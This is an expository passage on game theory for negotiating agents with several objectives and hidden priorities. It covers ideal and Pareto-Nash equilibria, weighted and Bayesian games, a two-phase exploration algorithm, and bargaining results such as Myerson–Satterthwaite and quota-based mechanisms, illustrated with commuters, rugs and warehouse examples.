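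The guarantee is narrower for mixed ideal equilibria, which are stable for all increasing utility functions under SER but only for linear ones under ESR. Suppose an opponent tosses a coin, and a player can choose between a certain (1, 1) and an action that gives (2, 2) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Both actions average (1, 1), so either can be part of an ideal equilibrium. But under ESR, a principal who needs at least 2 on each objective in a single play will switch from the first action to the second.

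The two commuters have no ideal equilibrium, because the taxi is always faster and the train is always cheaper. *Ideal equilibria in noncooperative multicriteria games* proves that the ideal equilibria of any finite game are the strategies that are Nash equilibria of several weighted games at once. The number of weighted games to check is at most the largest number of objectives that any player has, which is two for the commuters. If both care only about the fare, the only equilibrium is for both to take the train. If both care only about time, the only equilibrium is for both to take the taxi, so the two games have no equilibrium in common.

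A rough calculation shows how rare ideal equilibria are. Suppose two players have ten actions each and three objectives, and all payoffs are independent random numbers. The chance that a given action is a player's best reply on all three objectives is 1/10³. There are 100 pairs of actions, so the expected number of pure ideal equilibria is 100 × (1/10³)² = 1/10,000. With one objective, the expected number is 1. Ideal equilibria are probably even rarer in a negotiation, because actions that improve one objective tend to worsen another.

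An ideal equilibrium can also be a bad outcome for everyone. For example, the manufacturer and the supplier might submit demands at the same time and sign a contract only if the demands are compatible. They have 10 points to divide on each term, and without a contract both score 0 on everything. If both demand all 10 points on every term, neither can improve any objective by asking for less, because the other's demand leaves nothing. These demands are therefore an ideal equilibrium, even though the two sides lose the entire surplus.

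Small changes to a game can remove its ideal equilibria. If the train took 10 minutes, like the taxi, it would be cheaper and equally fast, so both players taking the train would be an ideal equilibrium. If the train were even a few seconds slower, that equilibrium would disappear. Deepan, Kumam and Chaipunya (2026) prove in *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games, interval-valued games* that if a sequence of games approaches a limit, and the games have ideal equilibria that also approach a limit, then the limiting strategies are an ideal equilibrium of the limiting game. An analyst can therefore rely on the limit of ideal equilibria found in increasingly accurate approximations of a game, but cannot assume that an ideal equilibrium of any one approximation is also an equilibrium of this kind in the actual game.

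### Weights known within a range

Analysts often know something about the weights, so they don't need stability under every conceivable weight. Deepan and colleagues prove their results for general ways of ordering payoff vectors, including comparing them only under the weights an analyst considers possible. If those weights are all blends of a few extreme cases, the analyst only needs to check the extremes. The gain from a deviation under a blend of weights is the same blend of its gains under the extreme weights, so a deviation that brings no gain at any extreme also brings none under a blend.

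This result applies to the commuters. If one commuter takes the train, the other, who puts weight w on cost, gets −(30 − 25w) from the train and −(10 + 10w) from a taxi alone, so the train is at least as good when w is 4/7 or more. Suppose all that anyone knows is that each commuter's weight on cost is between 0.6 and 0.9. Both taking the train is an equilibrium when each weight is 0.6 or 0.9, so it is an equilibrium for any pair of weights in that range.

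A ranking of priorities can be used in the same way. If a principal's ranking of three objectives is known, its weights are a blend of (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A delegate that knows only the other side's ranking, as in some of the car negotiations described earlier, can check whether an action is the other side's best reply under all three sets of weights. Often no action is, and then the ranking alone does not determine what the other side will do.

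In the 1959 version of Shapley's paper, Rigby suggested that sets of equilibria are worth finding, even if the work is tedious, because they limit the range over which anyone has to compare the objectives. The commuters' pure equilibria depend on only two thresholds. Sharing a taxi is stable when each commuter's weight on cost is 0.8 or less, and both taking the train is stable when each weight is 4/7 or more. Asking a commuter whether the weight is above 4/7 is easier than asking for an exact number.

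### Pareto-Nash equilibria and weighted games

A Pareto-Nash equilibrium requires only that no player, by acting alone, can improve one of its objectives without worsening another. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, study this equilibrium in Markov games, which last for several steps. At each step, the players observe a state, such as the current offers, and choose actions. These actions determine the players' payoff vectors and the probabilities of the next state. A player's policy gives the probability of each action at each step and state.

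They prove that every such game with finitely many players, states, actions and steps has a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. They give each player any list of strictly positive weights and replace its payoff vectors with weighted sums. This turns the game into an ordinary one, where working backwards from the last step produces a Nash equilibrium. That equilibrium is also Pareto-Nash. Because every weight is positive, a deviation that improved one of a player's objectives without worsening any other would raise the player's weighted sum, and no player can do that by deviating from a Nash equilibrium.

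A second theorem shows that this method can find all of them. Write G_w for the game in which w gives every player's weights and NE(G_w) for its set of Nash equilibria. Then

Pareto-Nash equilibria of G = ⋃ NE(G_w), taken over all strictly positive w.

To prove that every Pareto-Nash equilibrium can be obtained from some weights, Lin and colleagues start from such an equilibrium and construct its weights one player at a time. They fix the other players' policies and consider every expected payoff vector the player could reach. In a one-shot game, these vectors are mixtures of the vectors from the player's pure actions, so they form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Markov games are harder because changing an early action also changes which states come later. The proof therefore describes a policy by the probability of being in each state and taking each action at each step. These probabilities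 satisfy finitely many linear equations and inequalities, and the expected payoff vector is linear in them, so the reachable vectors again form a polytope.

The player's equilibrium vector is Pareto-optimal in this polytope, meaning that no reachable vector is better on one objective and at least as good on the rest. Any Pareto-optimal point of a polytope maximizes the weighted sum of the objectives for some strictly positive weights, so the player's policy is a best reply under those weights. Repeating the argument for each player gives weights for every player, and these may differ between players.

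The flat faces are essential. On a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0), the point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal, but it scores highest only under weights of 1 and 0, which ignore the second objective. Shapley warned of this problem in the 1956 memorandum, where he proved the equivalence for two-player games in which one player wants to raise every component and the other wants to lower it. Even in these games, finding all the equilibria requires giving the two players different weights, so their interests are no longer exactly opposed. Shapley also stated, without a full proof, that the result extends to other two-player games. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) gives a version for one-shot games with any number of players. The equivalence can fail outside finite games, and *Existence of equilibrium for multiobjective games in abstract convex spaces* (2013) notes that a Pareto equilibrium need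 not be an equilibrium of any weighted game.

### Stable for some weights, but not for the principal's

The existence theorem guarantees very little to a principal with hidden priorities. For example, a single player choosing between (1, 0) and (0, 1) can expect (q, 1 − q) if it plays the first action with probability q. Raising q improves the first objective and worsens the second, so every value of q gives a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. A principal with weights (0.7, 0.3) gets 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1, so it accepts only the first action. An even mixture gives it 0.2 less and the second action gives it 0.4 less, although both are Pareto-Nash equilibria.

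With w* for the principals' actual weights, all positive, the sets are related as follows:

⋂ NE(G_w) ⊆ NE(G_w*) ⊆ ⋃ NE(G_w).

The intersection on the left, over all weights, contains the ideal equilibria and is usually empty. The union on the right, over strictly positive weights, contains the Pareto-Nash equilibria and always has at least one member. The principals care about the set in the middle, but nobody can identify it without information about w*.

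The set of Pareto-Nash equilibria can include every pair of strategies. In the commuters' game, the taxi is faster and the train cheaper whatever the other commuter does, so every pair, pure or mixed, is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. For example, it is stable for one commuter to pay for a taxi alone while the other takes the train if the first commuter's weight on cost is at most 4/7 and the second's is at least 0.8. In the (Im)balancing Act game, every change of strategy moves payoff from one objective to the other at a rate of one to one, so every pair is again a Pareto-Nash equilibrium. Yet under SER, no pair is stable for the players' actual utility functions.

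*On Existence, Mixtures, Computation and Efficiency in Multi-objective Games* (Ismaili, 2018) shows that these games typically have many equilibria. In a small example, five shops each choose between two activities and care about both revenue and the natural resources that remain. Of the 32 combinations of activities, 13 are Pareto-Nash equilibria. More generally, if each of n players always has β Pareto-efficient replies to what the others do, and these replies are otherwise random, the expected number of pure equilibria is βⁿ. With five players and two efficient replies each, the expected number is 32, and the actual number is between 16 and 48 with probability at least 7/8.

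In the examples computed in *Distribution-Valued Games*, different weights led to Pareto-Nash equilibria that were far apart. Two delegates that each choose their own weights and compute an equilibrium may therefore end up with incompatible strategies. The paper recommends that an algorithm take the weights as an input instead of choosing them itself.

An equilibrium can be nearly stable even if the weights used to compute it were inferred only approximately. Lin and colleagues scale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, and their proofs show that a player's largest possible gain from deviating changes by at most H times the total change in its weights. Suppose a delegate plays an equilibrium of a one-shot game (H = 1) computed for weights (0.65, 0.35), while its principal's true weights are (0.7, 0.3). The total error is 0.1, so the principal could gain at most 0.1 from a different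 strategy if the other players keep theirs.

When utility is non-linear under ESR, the set of Pareto-Nash equilibria may leave out the principal's best choice. Ismaili considers a player who can choose (1, 4), (2, 2) or (4, 1). Choosing the first and last with equal probability gives an average of (2.5, 2.5), which is better than (2, 2) on both objectives, so the standard definition excludes (2, 2). But a principal who needs at least 2 on each objective in every play will accept only (2, 2). Ismaili proposes a broader definition that allows any mixture of Pareto-efficient actions, which includes (2, 2) but makes an already large set larger. The problem does not arise if everyone uses pure strategies and the analyst considers only deviations to other pure actions, because the pure Pareto-Nash equilibria then include every pure equilibrium that any strictly increasing utility functions could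 produce.

### A weaker equilibrium that is easier to measure

A learning algorithm usually finds an equilibrium only approximately, so it needs a measure of how far a policy is from being stable. Lin and colleagues use the weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium, in which no player alone can strictly improve all of its objectives at once. Write dₖᵢ for player k's gain on objective i from a deviation. Their measure, the weak Pareto-Nash gap, is

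gap = max over players k, max over deviations, min over objectives i of dₖᵢ.

This quantity is the largest amount by which some player could improve every objective at once. It equals zero exactly when the policies are a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium. An analyst who knows the rules of the game and the policies can compute it by solving one linear programme per player, without knowing anyone's weights.

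The weak Pareto-Nash equilibria are the Nash equilibria of games whose weights may include zeros. The gap is at most the largest gain any player could get by deviating in a weighted game, because the smallest entry of a vector cannot exceed a weighted average of its entries. An approximate Nash equilibrium for any weights is therefore also an approximate weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

A small gap is weak evidence that a principal is well served. Suppose a player can choose between payoffs of (0, 0) and (1, 0). Choosing (0, 0) gives up a gain on the first objective that would not reduce the second, but it is still a weak Pareto-Nash equilibrium with a gap of zero, because the second objective cannot improve. A principal who puts a weight of 0.9 on the first objective loses 0.9. Similarly, a pump buyer's delegate could accept needlessly slow delivery and still have a gap of zero, as long as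 it could not also get a better warranty. Lin and colleagues describe a second linear programme that detects such losses. It maximises a player's total gain over deviations that worsen no objective, and the policies are a full Pareto-Nash equilibrium if and only if this maximum is zero for every player.

### Exploring first and supplying the weights later

The rules of a game and its payoff vectors do not depend on how principals weigh the objectives. Lin and colleagues use this fact in a two-phase algorithm for games whose payoffs and transition probabilities are initially unknown.

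In the first phase, the agents play T episodes of H steps each, always from the same initial state, and ignore their own payoffs. For each step, state and combination of actions, the algorithm counts how often the agents have tried it and estimates the payoff vectors and the probabilities of the next state. It then rewards all the agents for visiting the situations where those estimates are least certain. A central planner picks the most informative combination of actions, because agents that chose separately might settle on a less informative one.

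In the second phase, someone supplies a list of weights for each player. The algorithm applies them to the estimated payoffs and computes a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game. It can repeat this phase for any number of sets of weights without collecting new data.

The main theorem states that

T = Õ(H⁴S²A / ε²)

episodes are enough. Here S is the number of states, A is the number of combinations of actions, and ε is the most that any player should be able to gain by deviating. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a failure probability chosen in advance, the result holds for all possible weights at once, including weights chosen after looking at the data. The computed policies are then within ε of a Nash equilibrium for the weights supplied. That is a much better guarantee for a principal than a small weak Pareto-Nash gap, which follows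 from it.

One phase of exploration can serve infinitely many sets of weights because, if the estimate for each objective is off by at most some amount, any weighted average of the estimates is off by at most the same amount. Errors in the transition probabilities do not depend on the weights. So after enough exploration, the estimated value of every policy is within some small η of its true value for every set of weights. No agent can gain by deviating in the estimated game, and moving to the true game can change the values of the original policy and the deviation by at most η each. The true gain is therefore at most 2η, and the algorithm explores until 2η is no more than ε.

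The full version of the bound, with N players and M objectives, is

T ≥ (1568 · H⁴S²A / ε²) · log(16NMSAH(T + 1) / δ).

In a small negotiation with three objectives, ten rounds, ten states and two agents with three possible moves each, A is 9. If total payoffs lie between 0 and 10 on each objective, the formula gives about 2.4 trillion episodes for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. This is a worst-case figure, and the agents in the researchers' own simulations trained for only 8,000 episodes, but it means that the theorem gives no practical assurance at realistic amounts of data. The formula is more useful for seeing how the required number of episodes grows. Adding objectives barely raises it, because M appears only inside the logarithm, but adding agents raises it steeply, since ten agents with three moves each have 59,049 combinations of actions.

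For weights fixed in advance, Lin and colleagues prove a bound of the same form with the constant 450 in place of 1568. The number of episodes guaranteed to suffice is therefore only about three and a half times larger when the weights are revealed after exploration.

The result depends on several assumptions that negotiating firms may not meet:

- Utility must be linear, so the theorem does not cover a buyer with a deadline.
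- A central learner must choose the agents' actions during exploration and see every player's payoff vectors. Competing firms would have to share this information, or explore in a simulator.
- The second phase needs an exact solver for Nash equilibria, which are hard to compute even in one-shot games. If the solver is off by α, the guarantee weakens from ε to α + ε.
- Every player's weights must be available before the second phase begins.

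A game can also have several equilibria for the same weights, as the commuters' game does when both give cost a weight of 0.7. If each commuter ran a different solver, one might take a taxi expecting to share it while the other waited for the train. The delegates therefore need to agree on a solver as well as the weights.

The algorithm thus handles priorities that are unknown to the designer, but not priorities that are unknown to the other side, because whoever runs the second phase has to know everyone's weights. The theorem also does not address whether principals would report their weights truthfully.

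### Probabilities over possible utility functions

In the late 1960s, the economist John Harsanyi developed the standard way to analyse games with hidden preferences. In a Bayesian game, each player has one of several types, which here are possible utility functions. Each player knows its own type but not the others'. The players share a probability distribution over the types, called the common prior. A player's strategy specifies an action for each type it might have. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, no type of any player can raise its expected utility by changing its action, given the other players' strategies and the probabilities of their types.

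With finitely many types and actions, such an equilibrium exists under ESR. To prove this, we treat a player's complete plan, with one action for each type, as a single action in a larger game. A player with two types and three actions has 3² = 9 plans. Each player's payoff from a combination of plans is their utility from the outcomes, averaged over the types using the common prior. This is an ordinary game with finitely many actions and single-number payoffs, so Nash's theorem applies. The utility functions can have any shape, including jumps, as in games with known utilities.

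Suppose each commuter's weight on cost is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, with probability 1/3 each, independently of the other's. As before, a commuter with a weight of 0.5 always takes the taxi and one with a weight of 0.9 always takes the train. A commuter with a weight of 0.7 prefers the taxi if the other commuter takes it with probability r above 9/14, or about 0.64. There are two equilibria. In one, commuters with a weight of 0.7 take the taxi, so r is 2/3 and the taxi is better for them. In the other, they take the train, so r is 1/3 and the train is better for them. In both equilibria, neither commuter needs to learn the other's actual weight.

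The outcome depends on the prior. If the three probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, r is at most 0.6, and the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which these commuters take the train. Firms that buy delegates from different developers have no obvious source for a shared set of probabilities. An equilibrium still exists if the delegates' beliefs differ, because the proof can treat each type as a separate player with its own beliefs. But the delegates would then have to know each other's beliefs to predict each other's behaviour.

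Probabilities can also describe a delegate's uncertainty about its own principal's priorities. With linear utility, the delegate can use the average of the possible weights. If it thinks that (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) are equally likely, it should act as if the weights were (0.5, 0.5), which makes it indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Even a short answer from the principal would be valuable, since the wrong action gives the principal 0.4 less utility than the right one.

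Under SER with non-linear utility, an equilibrium is again not guaranteed to exist. A game with known utility functions is a Bayesian game with one type per player, so the (Im)balancing Act game is a counterexample. An equilibrium can also fail to exist when there is a little uncertainty about the utility functions. Suppose the same two players meet throughout, and each independently has its original utility function with a probability above 12/13. As shown earlier, whatever the strategies, at least one player with its original utility function can gain 2/3 or more by changing its strategy against an opponent who also has its original one. Against any other type, the same change can lower its utility by at most 8. The expected gain is therefore more than (12/13) · (2/3) − (1/13) · 8 = 0, so no equilibrium exists.

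A different kind of uncertainty does restore an equilibrium. Suppose player 1 always slightly favours one of the objectives, which adds a small multiple of p₁ or p₂ to its utility, and player 2 considers the two equally likely. If player 2 plays middle, a player 1 who favours the first objective strictly prefers left, and one who favours the second strictly prefers right. Middle is player 2's best reply to this, so these strategies form an equilibrium. Against a single opponent, it has the same weakness as the equilibrium in beliefs described earlier. It is more plausible if player 2 meets a different opponent each time, as a supplier might meet different buyers. The supplier's payoffs then average (2, 2), the best balance it can get, and learning about one buyer doesn't help it predict the next.

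## Proofs about bargaining when each side hides its priorities

The equilibria above are for games with fixed rules, but negotiating parties can often choose the rules, for example by using a mediator or settling all the terms at once. Economists have therefore asked whether any rules would lead parties with hidden priorities to the best available deal. The answer is usually no when there is only one issue. When there are several, it depends on what the parties know about the total surplus and whether their offers can cover several issues together.

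### Trading across issues and lying about priorities

Suppose A and B must divide two issues and can split each in any proportion. A values all of issue 1 at 8 and all of issue 2 at 2, while B values them at 2 and 8. Each gets 5 if they split both issues evenly, but 8 if A takes issue 1 and B takes issue 2.

A mediator who does not know these values could ask both parties for them and choose the division that maximises the product of their reported utilities, where each party's utility is zero if they reach no deal. Economists call this division the Nash bargaining solution. If both parties are honest, A gets issue 1 and B gets issue 2.

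A can do better by reporting values of 3 and 7. It still gets all of issue 1, because its reported value for that issue is higher than B's. If it also gets a fraction q of issue 2, the product of the reported utilities is

(3 + 7q) · 8(1 − q),

which is highest at q = 2/7. A's true utility rises to 8 + 2 · (2/7) = 8.57, B's falls to 5.71, and the total falls from 16 to 14.29. The lie works because A seems to be giving up the issue it cares about most, so the mediator compensates it with part of that issue.

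A could get almost 8.75 by reporting a value for issue 1 just above B's 2. But if A reports values of 1 and 9, the mediator gives issue 1 to B, and A gets only 5/8 of issue 2, which is worth 1.25 to it. A therefore needs a good idea of B's values to lie safely. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, also note that a party that pretends to want what the other side wants may end up with most of the good it values less.

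B can lie in the same way by reporting values of 7 and 3. The table shows the true utilities, A's first.

| | B reports (2, 8), honestly | B reports (7, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports (8, 2), honestly** | 8; 8 | 5.71; 8.57 |
| **A reports (3, 7)** | 8.57; 5.71 | 2; 2 |

If both lie, each gets the issue it values less, and both do worse than if they had split everything evenly. If these are the only reports available, the game is Chicken. It has two equilibria in which one party lies and the other is honest, and a third in which each lies with probability 2/15.

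### One issue: the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that hidden values make some loss unavoidable even if the parties are trading a single good and can pay each other money. The seller privately knows its cost s, and the buyer privately knows its value b. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, prove the theorem under these conditions:

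- The cost and the value are independent of each other. Each comes from an interval in which every number is possible, and both parties know the probabilities.
- Trade might create a gain, but neither party can be sure of it in advance. The highest possible value is above the lowest possible cost, and the lowest possible value is below the highest possible cost.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, so they care only about their average gain in money.

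Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the parties trade exactly when b exceeds s, unless an outsider subsidises them or one of them takes part despite expecting to lose.

The theorem covers every sequence of offers and counteroffers. A mediator could ask the parties for their values and carry out their equilibrium strategies for them, and honest reports would then be an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to show that no mediator can both obtain honest reports and always produce efficient trade.

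For honesty to be each party's best choice and for every efficient trade to happen, the mediator has to give each party the whole gain from trade, b − s, apart from a fixed fee. Here b is the buyer's value and s is the seller's cost. Before fees, the buyer pays s and the seller receives b, so the mediator loses b − s on every trade. Entry fees can recover some of this loss only if they don't exceed the expected gain of each party's least eager type. If cost and value are both uniform between 0 and 1, the least eager types are a seller with a cost of 1 and a buyer with a value of 0. They never trade, so they won't pay an entry fee. The average gain per meeting is 1/6, counting meetings without a trade as zero, so efficient trade would need an average subsidy of 1/6.

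Some departures from the conditions can make efficiency possible. If every possible value is above every possible cost, a fixed price between the two ranges always leads to efficient trade. Efficient trade may also be possible if the cost and the value are correlated, or if the parties are uncertain only about how much delay costs the other. Competition also reduces the loss from hidden information. Ausubel and colleagues report that with m buyers and m sellers in one market, this loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m². A manufacturer with many possible suppliers can therefore expect to lose less from hidden costs than one with a single supplier.

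### How much a simple auction can recover

In the double auction studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), the buyer and the seller submit sealed offers at the same time. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. With costs and values uniform between 0 and 1, the game has an equilibrium in which both sides use linear rules:

seller's offer = 2s/3 + 1/4

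buyer's offer = 2b/3 + 1/12

A seller with a cost of 0.4 asks for about 0.517, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.483, so they miss a gain of 0.2. In general, they trade only if b − s is at least 1/4. The difference x = b − s has density 1 − x for x between 0 and 1, so the average surplus is

∫ x(1 − x) dx from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

compared with 1/6 if every beneficial trade took place. The auction thus captures 84% of the possible surplus. Under these conditions, no other procedure does better on average without a subsidy.

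The parties have to walk away from deals they know to be good. Ausubel and colleagues note that with probability 7/32, the offers reveal a positive gain smaller than 1/4. The parties would then want to negotiate again, but if they expected to, they would make different initial offers. A delegate that can bind itself not to reopen talks, perhaps because the other side can read its code, has an advantage here over a human negotiator.

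The auction also has many other equilibria, which vary widely in efficiency. In eight experiments reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, people captured a large part of the gains from trade, and their behaviour broadly matched the linear equilibrium. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* discusses a procedure that uses outside money to pay the parties a bonus, so that honest bidding is the best strategy whatever the other side does, but the people who tried it still shaded their bids.

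### What several issues change

When parties bargain over several issues, they can compensate each other with concessions instead of money, but they can lie about their relative priorities. The total surplus may also be easier to predict than the gain on any one issue.

*A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) illustrates this with Alice, who sells rugs, and Bob, a potential buyer. Each rug is worth 0 or 8 to Alice and 2 or 10 to Bob, with equal probability, so both can gain from a sale unless Alice values the rug at 8 and Bob values it at 2. If every such sale takes place, the average surplus is 3.5 per rug.

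With a single rug, some loss is again unavoidable. Let p be the price when Alice values the rug at 0 and Bob values it at 10. The price must be at least 8 when Alice values the rug at 8, and at most 2 when Bob values it at 2. If Alice values the rug at 0 but claims 8, she gets at least 8 from a high-value Bob and loses a sale to a low-value Bob worth at most 2, so p must be at least 6 to keep her honest. The same reasoning for a high-value Bob shows that p must be at most 4, so no price satisfies both conditions. Under the best procedure, the parties trade only five times out of six when the gain is 2, which lowers the average surplus from 3.5 to 3.33.

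The loss is smaller here than in the double auction because each side has only two possible values. It remains if Alice and Bob negotiate over many rugs separately, but they can sometimes avoid it by negotiating over the rugs together.

### Honesty bought with inefficiency

Pratt and Zeckhauser study parties who divide several goods without money. Suppose firms A and B rent a warehouse together and must divide its floor space and loading-dock time. B values all the floor space at 5 and all the dock time at 6. A is busy one month in three and quiet the rest. It values all the floor space at 10 and all the dock time at 9 in busy months, and at 2 and 0 in quiet months. Only A knows which kind of month it is.

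If the firms could observe A's workload, they would get the highest average total by giving A everything in busy months and B everything in quiet ones. But a quiet A would then claim to be busy to get floor space worth 2 to it. The firms can prevent this by always giving A the floor space, which lowers the total by 3 in each quiet month, or 6 every three months. They can also prevent it by never giving A the floor space, which lowers the total by 5 in the one busy month. The second rule has the smaller loss, so an A that reports being busy gets only dock time, and a quiet A has nothing to gain by lying.

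In busy months, this leaves A with dock time, worth 9, and B with floor space, worth 5. Swapping would raise A's value to 10 and B's to 6. But if A expected B to agree to a swap, it could claim to be busy in a quiet month, receive dock time it cannot use, and swap it for floor space. The firms therefore have to rule out swaps in advance.

Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that this pattern is typical. If A would lie under the best full-information division, the best division that keeps A honest usually leaves the parties, after at least one of A's reports, with an allocation that both would want to change. This happens because, when A reports "busy", the rule for dividing the goods gives positive weight to the utilities of a busy A and of B, and negative weight to the utility of a quiet A who might make the same report. An efficient division between the busy A and B would give the quiet A's utility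 no weight. The exception is when A's marginal values for all the goods are in the same proportion whether A is busy or quiet, because no good is then better than another to withhold as a deterrent to lying.

Both parties must know A's possible utility functions and how likely each one is. They must also be able to commit before A learns which one applies. Two delegates that always accept Pareto improvements would find the swap and so remove A's reason to be honest.

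### Linking many decisions with a quota

*Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows how to give parties a reason to report their values honestly when similar decisions arise many times. A designer works out how often each value should occur and requires every party's reports to match those frequencies. If half of a seller's rugs should be worth 0 to her and half 8, she must report 0 for half of them and 8 for the other half. The designer then applies the efficient rule to each rug. A seller who overstates the value of one rug has to understate the value of another, so she cannot claim a high value for every rug.

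Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with four rugs. Each rug is worth 0 or 8 to Alice and 2 or 10 to Bob. Each of the four combinations occurs once, but neither of them knows which rug has which combination. Alice must label two rugs 0 and two rugs 8, Bob must label two rugs 2 and two rugs 10, and Bob pays a total of 15 for the rugs he gets. If both are honest, they trade three rugs that are worth 8 to Alice and 22 to Bob, so each gains 7. If Alice labels a rug 8 when it is worth 0 to her, she has to label one worth 8 as 0, and Bob always gets the rugs she labels 0. Since the total price is fixed, the lie cannot help her, whatever Bob reports.

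A quota would also have stopped the lie in the opening example. Suppose the mediator knows that each party values one issue at 8 and the other at 2, and splits both issues evenly if the two reports are the same. A can then no longer report 3 and 7. If B is honest, A gets 8 by being honest and 5 by claiming to prefer issue 2. If B lies, A gets 5 by being honest and 2 by lying. So A does better by being honest in both cases, as does B.

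With independent values, actual frequencies rarely match the quota exactly. A seller with 100 rugs will value about 50 of them at 8, with a standard deviation of 5, so she often has to mislabel a few even if she wants to be honest. With 10,000 rugs the standard deviation is 50, which is 0.5% of the rugs rather than 5%. The theorem therefore guarantees approximate efficiency, which improves as the number of decisions grows. It assumes that values are independent between the parties and across decisions, and that each party's total utility is the sum of its utilities from the individual decisions. It does not require money transfers.

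The hardest condition to meet in practice is that the designer must know the frequencies. If 70% of a manufacturer's orders are urgent but the quota allows only 50%, the manufacturer must describe a fifth of all its orders as less urgent than they are. But the designer does not need to know the value of any particular order. A purchasing platform with records of thousands of similar contracts might be able to set such quotas, but two firms negotiating a single pump contract could not.

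### When the total surplus is known

Jackson, Sonnenschein and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiations with Multidimensional Uncertainty and the Efficiency of Integrated Deals*, show that parties do not need a designer if they know the total surplus, even if neither knows which bundle produces it. In the example of the four rugs, the surplus is always 14, but Alice does not know which of her rugs Bob values most.

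The 2016 draft by Jackson and colleagues proves the main theorem for parties who alternate offers and lose something with every round of delay. A party can make an offer in either of two forms:

- It can name a price for every possible bundle and let the other side choose.
- It can state its value for each item and demand a fixed total gain. If Alice makes such an offer and Bob accepts, he picks the rugs he wants and pays her stated values for them plus the gain she demanded.

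A complete price list for 20 rugs has more than a million entries, while the second form needs only 21 numbers. In *Negotiation as the Art of the Deal* (Sonnenschein, Jackson and colleagues, 2018), where the gains are five times those in the rug example, the seller demands a gain of 35 by offering two bundles of three goods at 75 each.

Bob keeps everything above what he pays Alice, so he chooses the bundle with the largest surplus. He accepts Alice's offer only if it gives him at least what he could expect from rejecting it, so the most she can get is the total surplus minus that amount. An honest offer already gives her that much, so she has no reason to misstate her values. However, she has to know the total surplus to know how much to demand.

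The parties must also know how costly delay is for each other. If a gain one round later is worth δ_A times as much to Alice as the same gain now, and δ_B times as much to Bob, then in every equilibrium they agree immediately on an efficient bundle. If Alice makes the first offer, she gets

(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B)

of the surplus and Bob gets the rest. With both factors at 0.9, Alice gets 7.37 and Bob gets 6.63, so Bob pays 15.37 for the three rugs.

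The theorem allows values to be correlated, and the same rules work for any probabilities, but offers must cover several items. Suppose Alice has two rugs that are worth nothing to her, and Bob values one at 2 and the other at 10, but she does not know which is which. Selling him both would create a surplus of 12. If she must price them separately, she can sell both in the first round only by asking at most 2 for each, or 4 in total. She does better by charging more, selling the rug that Bob values at 10 and leaving the other until later. Jackson and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of this separate bargaining, at least one rug remains unsold after the first round.

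#### How realistic is a known total?

One argument for assuming a known total is that uncertainty averages out across independent issues, but this takes many issues. The surplus on one rug has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 3.84. The table shows how uncertainty about the total falls as the number of independent rugs grows.

| Number of rugs | Expected surplus | Standard deviation | As a share of the expected surplus |
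|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 7.7 | 55% |
| 10 | 35 | 12.1 | 35% |
| 100 | 350 | 38.4 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 35,000 | 384 | 1.1% |

A contract with ten terms, like the one in the car negotiations described earlier, would therefore leave the parties quite unsure of the total, unless they had some other way to estimate it. A dean and a prospective professor, for example, may agree on the appointment's overall worth without either knowing how the other weighs salary against teaching. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that two partners dividing ten tasks may have a fair idea of how well they can do. Alice could rank the tasks from 1 to 10 and let Bob assign them, provided that her tasks have an average rank of 4. A random assignment would average 5.5, and if the partners had completely different favourites, each could average 3.

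Even slight uncertainty about the total creates many additional equilibria, which depend on the parties drawing extreme conclusions from unexpected offers. The 2016 draft restores approximate efficiency by assuming that each party occasionally makes a mistake, so that no offer is completely unexpected.

Jackson and colleagues cite labour disputes as indirect evidence. In the United States after 1990, strikes took up about 20 minutes per worker per year, although unions and employers know little about how much the other side values many contract terms. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, since strikes could be rare for other reasons, such as their high cost to both sides.

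The 2025 paper also tests the theory in the laboratory. The experiments focused on the number of items and on communication between the parties, according to *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (2021), an early version of a related study. Participants could infer the total surplus from the distribution of costs and values. Jackson and colleagues found that efficient trade was possible despite the hidden information, but only if the set of possible offers was rich enough. They also ran experiments in which the total was unknown or only approximately known.

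### Two assets and who owns them

A negotiation over two assets has too few issues for uncertainty to average out. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) shows that efficient trade can still be possible, depending on who owns the assets and whether they are complements or substitutes. Each party has private values for each asset and for the pair. The assets are complements if the pair is worth more than the sum of its parts, and substitutes if it is worth less.

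| | One party owns both assets | Each party owns one asset |
|---|---|---|
| **Complements** | Efficiency impossible | Efficiency possible |
| **Substitutes** | Efficiency possible | Efficiency impossible |

"Possible" here means that some distributions of values allow an efficient procedure, not that all of them do.

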